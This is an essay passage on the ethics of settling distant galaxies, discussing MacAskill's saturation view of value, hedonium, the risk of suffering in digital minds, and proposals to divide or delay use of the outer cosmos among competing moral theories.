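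A rare outcome is more likely if people aim for it. Very few arrangements of metal can fly, yet engineers build aircraft every day. The comparison is limited, though, because engineers agree about what counts as flying.

### Two hedonists

Forethought considers two people who both become hedonistic utilitarians after long reflection. They would still have to agree on what pleasure is, which brains or machines produce it most efficiently, and which experiences are best. Science might settle the question of efficiency. Agreeing on the best experiences is harder, because if there are no objective moral facts, nothing about an experience fixes how good it is, and each hedonist can only consult the preferences they hold after reflection. Humans share many preferences, but these developed from experiences humans can have, and the best use of a galaxy might be to produce an experience that no human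 could have. Forethought compares the chance of agreement to that of two people picking the same needle out of an astronomically large haystack.

Suppose ten hedonists had equal shares of the galaxies, and each thought the others' favourite experiences were a tenth as good as their own. Each would get 10% of the possible value from their own share and 9% from the other nine shares combined. A treaty that gave the outer region to "hedonism" would therefore leave most of the decision open.

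If there are objective moral facts, people are more likely to end up with the same moral beliefs. But the truth might be so strange that hardly anyone would act on it. Some hedonists hold that feeling a pleasure puts us in direct contact with its goodness, so anyone who had felt two pleasures could compare them. This would settle disputes about which is better if a single mind could feel both. However, the best experiences might be possible only for minds very different from ours, and a person who became such a mind to find out might not be able to change back and tell others.

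### Copies or variety

Most impartial theories agree on one thing, which is that the ideal galaxy contains endless copies of whatever is best. MacAskill calls this the monoculture problem in *The Saturation View*, a draft that Forethought published in April 2026. It follows from two principles that seem harmless:

- If everybody is at least as well off and somebody is better off, the world is better.
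- If two worlds have the same number of people at each level of wellbeing, they are equally good.

A world of very different people who all have excellent lives would be better, by the first principle, if everyone were raised to the level of the happiest person among them. If everyone were then replaced with exact copies of that person, the levels would not change, so by the second principle the new world would be just as good. The world of copies is therefore better than the original, varied one.

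MacAskill thinks this is wrong. He asks us to imagine a moment of love or insight more wonderful than anything in human history, which never happens because all the resources go to another moment that is very slightly better. He also thinks that few people with billions of years to live would spend them reliving their single best experience, even if they could never get bored. If variety matters within a life, it may matter across lives. A sceptic can reply that variety only seems valuable because it helps us learn and protects us if we are wrong about what is best. MacAskill accepts that this explains part of the intuition, but he doesn't think it explains all of it.

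On his theory, every possible kind of experience has a place on something like a colour wheel, with similar kinds close together. A happy experience lights up its own spot and the area around it. Extra copies add less and less brightness, up to a fixed maximum. Leaving out weights that let some kinds count for more than others, the value of a world is

V = ∫ φ(I⁺) − ∫ φ(I⁻)

where I⁺ and I⁻ are the amounts of happiness and suffering at or near each spot, and φ rises ever more slowly towards 1. The integrals add up the brightness over the whole wheel.

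Forethought illustrates this with a grid of nine squares and φ(x) = x/(x + 1). An experience spreads its wellbeing evenly over its own square and every square that touches it, so a kind of experience in the middle of one side covers six squares. If 90 units of wellbeing all come from that kind, each of the six squares gets 15 and the world is worth 6 × 15/16, or about 5.6. Ten times as much wellbeing of the same kind would raise this only to 5.96. Splitting the original 90 units equally between two kinds on opposite sides of the grid would raise it to 8.1, because all nine squares would receive some wellbeing.

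In the full theory, one kind of experience lights only a tiny part of the wheel. Suppose, as before, that it takes 10^36 copies to get half the value available from one kind, and that a galaxy holds 10^45 minds. About 100 stars would be enough to get halfway, and one galaxy would provide all but a billionth of the value. Filling the other 20 billion galaxies with identical hedonium could add only that last billionth. A second galaxy would do about a billion times more good with a different kind of mind than with more copies, even if the new minds got only a billionth as much wellbeing from it. If there were 10^24 kinds worth having, dividing the outer region equally among them would be about 2 × 10^19 times as good as filling it with one. That would still achieve only about a 50,000th of the highest possible value, so someone who held this theory would want every galaxy as much as a total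 utilitarian does.

*the saturation view some responses* contrasts the theory with a more radical idea that Bostrom called Unification. On that idea, two minds in exactly the same state of bliss are one, so 20 billion galaxies of identical hedonium would contain no more experience than a single copy. Bostrom argued against Unification in 2006. MacAskill's theory does not need it, because on his theory each copy has its own experience but adds less value than the last.

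The builders would need much more detail than the theory provides. They would need to know, for example, whether a butterfly on a daisy is a different kind of experience from a butterfly on a marigold, or nearly the same. Forethought says that for now we should treat the distances on the wheel as mathematical devices for getting plausible results. That may be enough for philosophy, but two supporters who drew the wheel differently would fill the galaxies with different things, just as the two hedonists would.

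MacAskill also prefers to count experiences rather than whole lives, because otherwise the theory would favour helping people with unusual lives over worse-off people with ordinary ones. Builders could therefore satisfy the theory with an enormous collection of separate moments, with the proposal on one computer and the marigold on another. Anyone who objected to the butterflies because they had no lives would object to this collection too.

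Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* rejects the idea of mapping experience in advance. It argues that people discover what is worth caring about by living, and that a planner cannot collect this knowledge and compute with it. If so, the outer region should contain people who are free to work out their own aims, and nobody should decide now what the best galaxy looks like. This plan is attractive, but its results might be far from the best according to any particular theory of value.

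Finally, the value of what we build would depend on what exists elsewhere. If the universe is infinite, every kind of experience may already have endless copies, and total value may already be as high as it can get. Nothing we did in the outer region would then change it. Forethought leans towards a version that uses infinitely small numbers, in which one more happy mind still improves the world by an infinitesimal amount, so the builders would still have an infinitesimal reason to build.

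### Minds that feel nothing

A galaxy full of computers might contain no experience at all. Total utilitarians could hedge against this by giving some galaxies to beings with bodies, but that would lower expected wellbeing. Builders who used all of a star's light as efficiently as the Earth uses its share could support about 1.6 × 10^19 people. Arbital's estimate for digital minds is 600,000 times higher. Someone who simply maximised expected wellbeing would therefore think it right to choose computers everywhere, even if there were only a 1 in 100,000 chance that computers could feel anything and the result would almost certainly have no value.

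### Minds that suffer

An outer region full of misery would be much worse than an empty one. *Stratified Utopia* describes a "stratified dystopia", in which the shells contain the opposite of what people value and the outermost ones are devoted to producing suffering as efficiently as possible. This could happen without anyone intending it. For example, a design that removed boredom might also remove a mind's ability to signal distress, and machines would copy that fault with the rest of the design.

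Forethought notes that on some views that give suffering far more weight than happiness, settling other star systems would be a moral catastrophe under any system for allocating them, and the only good outcome might be to leave most of the cosmos as a permanent nature reserve. MacAskill estimates that suffering should get about four to ten times the weight of happiness. At a weight of ten, misery in a little over 9% of the outer region would cancel out equally intense happiness in the rest, and at a weight of four, it would take 20%. A well-run outer region would still be worth having at those weights, but with a high enough weight on suffering, no safeguard would be good enough.

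Even the strictest view does not clearly support staying at home. If other civilisations would otherwise take the galaxies and treat their inhabitants worse, people who want to prevent suffering might have to send spacecraft to occupy the galaxies and keep them empty.

Suffering is also where MacAskill's theory has the most trouble. If suffering saturates as happiness does, then once enough copies of some torment exist, further copies make the world almost no worse. It could then be better to add an arbitrarily large amount of similar suffering along with one barely happy new life than to do nothing. Forethought calls this the "cheap suffering" problem and considers it part of the strongest case against the theory. Machines in the outer region could make enough copies for this problem to arise.

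The alternative is to put a limit on how much happiness can count, but none on suffering. Even the tiniest chance of enough suffering would then outweigh a near-certain utopia, and planners would have to devote themselves entirely to preventing that suffering. Forethought also thinks varied torments may be worse than one torment repeated, though it finds this intuition less clear than the corresponding one about happiness.

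### Waiting before building

The most obvious remedy is to wait. A century's delay would put about 300 galaxies out of reach, a small loss in exchange for finding out whether computers can feel. But waiting helps much more with facts than with values, since people may disagree more about values after further reflection. Baum and Owe add that almost every important decision involves some uncertainty, so they doubt that uncertainty alone could justify leaving the cosmos untouched forever.

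MacAskill suggests aiming for "viatopia", his term for a state of society from which people could reach a near-best future even if they don't yet know what that future is. In viatopia, existential risk would be very low, many moral views would flourish, and people would make major decisions through careful reflection. If the proposal adopted this aim, a treaty could still fix the edge of the preserve, but the outer region would have no assigned purpose.

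### Dividing the outer region among theories

Baum and Owe's pie slices would let each group optimise its own part of the outer region. Suppose there are ten equally likely theories with linear values, and that on each theory, what the other nine favour is worthless. If the builders give everything to one theory, they have a 10% chance of achieving all the possible value, whereas ten equal slices would certainly achieve 10% of it. Slicing therefore removes the risk of complete failure but has the same expected value, and the result would not be mostly great on any of the ten theories. The gains are larger on theories with a ceiling, because a tenth of the galaxies may be nearly as good as all of them, and on the saturation view, because the slices would at least differ from one another.

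Slicing can also do harm, because one group may consider another group's ideal disastrous. On the critical-level view described above, a galaxy of one-second minds counts as −9 if a galaxy with one enormous mind counts as +1. If a tenth of the galaxies contained one-second minds and the rest each contained one enormous mind, the total would be almost exactly zero.

If the outer region were divided into slices, the cosmos would be split between humans and several groups who disagreed about what impartial value is, rather than simply between humans and impartial value. The treaty would then need borders between those groups as well as one around the preserve.

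### A floor against suffering

A rule against extreme suffering in every slice would prevent the worst of these conflicts with little sacrifice, since hardly any theory of value requires extreme suffering. The strictness of the rule matters a great deal. A ban on all pain would allow hedonium but exclude people with flourishing lives, who still grieve and fail. It would therefore settle one of the main disputes about what to build, even though it looks neutral. A milder rule would not satisfy someone who thinks one miserable star system in 10^22 would halve the value of the future.

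The rule would also be impossible to apply without knowing which machines can feel. Even with that knowledge, somebody would have to inspect the outer region, so the groups there would have less independence than the original proposals suggest.

### Building something that can be changed

Settlers could begin with uses they can undo, such as collecting energy, storing it and studying their surroundings without creating any minds. A star like the Sun shines for about 10 billion years, so waiting a million years would use up a ten-thousandth of its life. Once minds live around a star, changing the plan could mean replacing them, and the preserve was meant to spare humans that choice. The easiest uses to reverse are therefore those with no conscious inhabitants, and a total utilitarian would see no value in them until the waiting was over.

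A better way to learn would be to try different designs on a small scale. A mistake around one star would be much less bad than the same mistake around 10^21 stars. People on Earth could learn from a trial only if it happened nearby, since a report from Andromeda would take 2.5 million years to arrive, so if the preserve covered the Milky Way, the first hedonium would have to be inside it.
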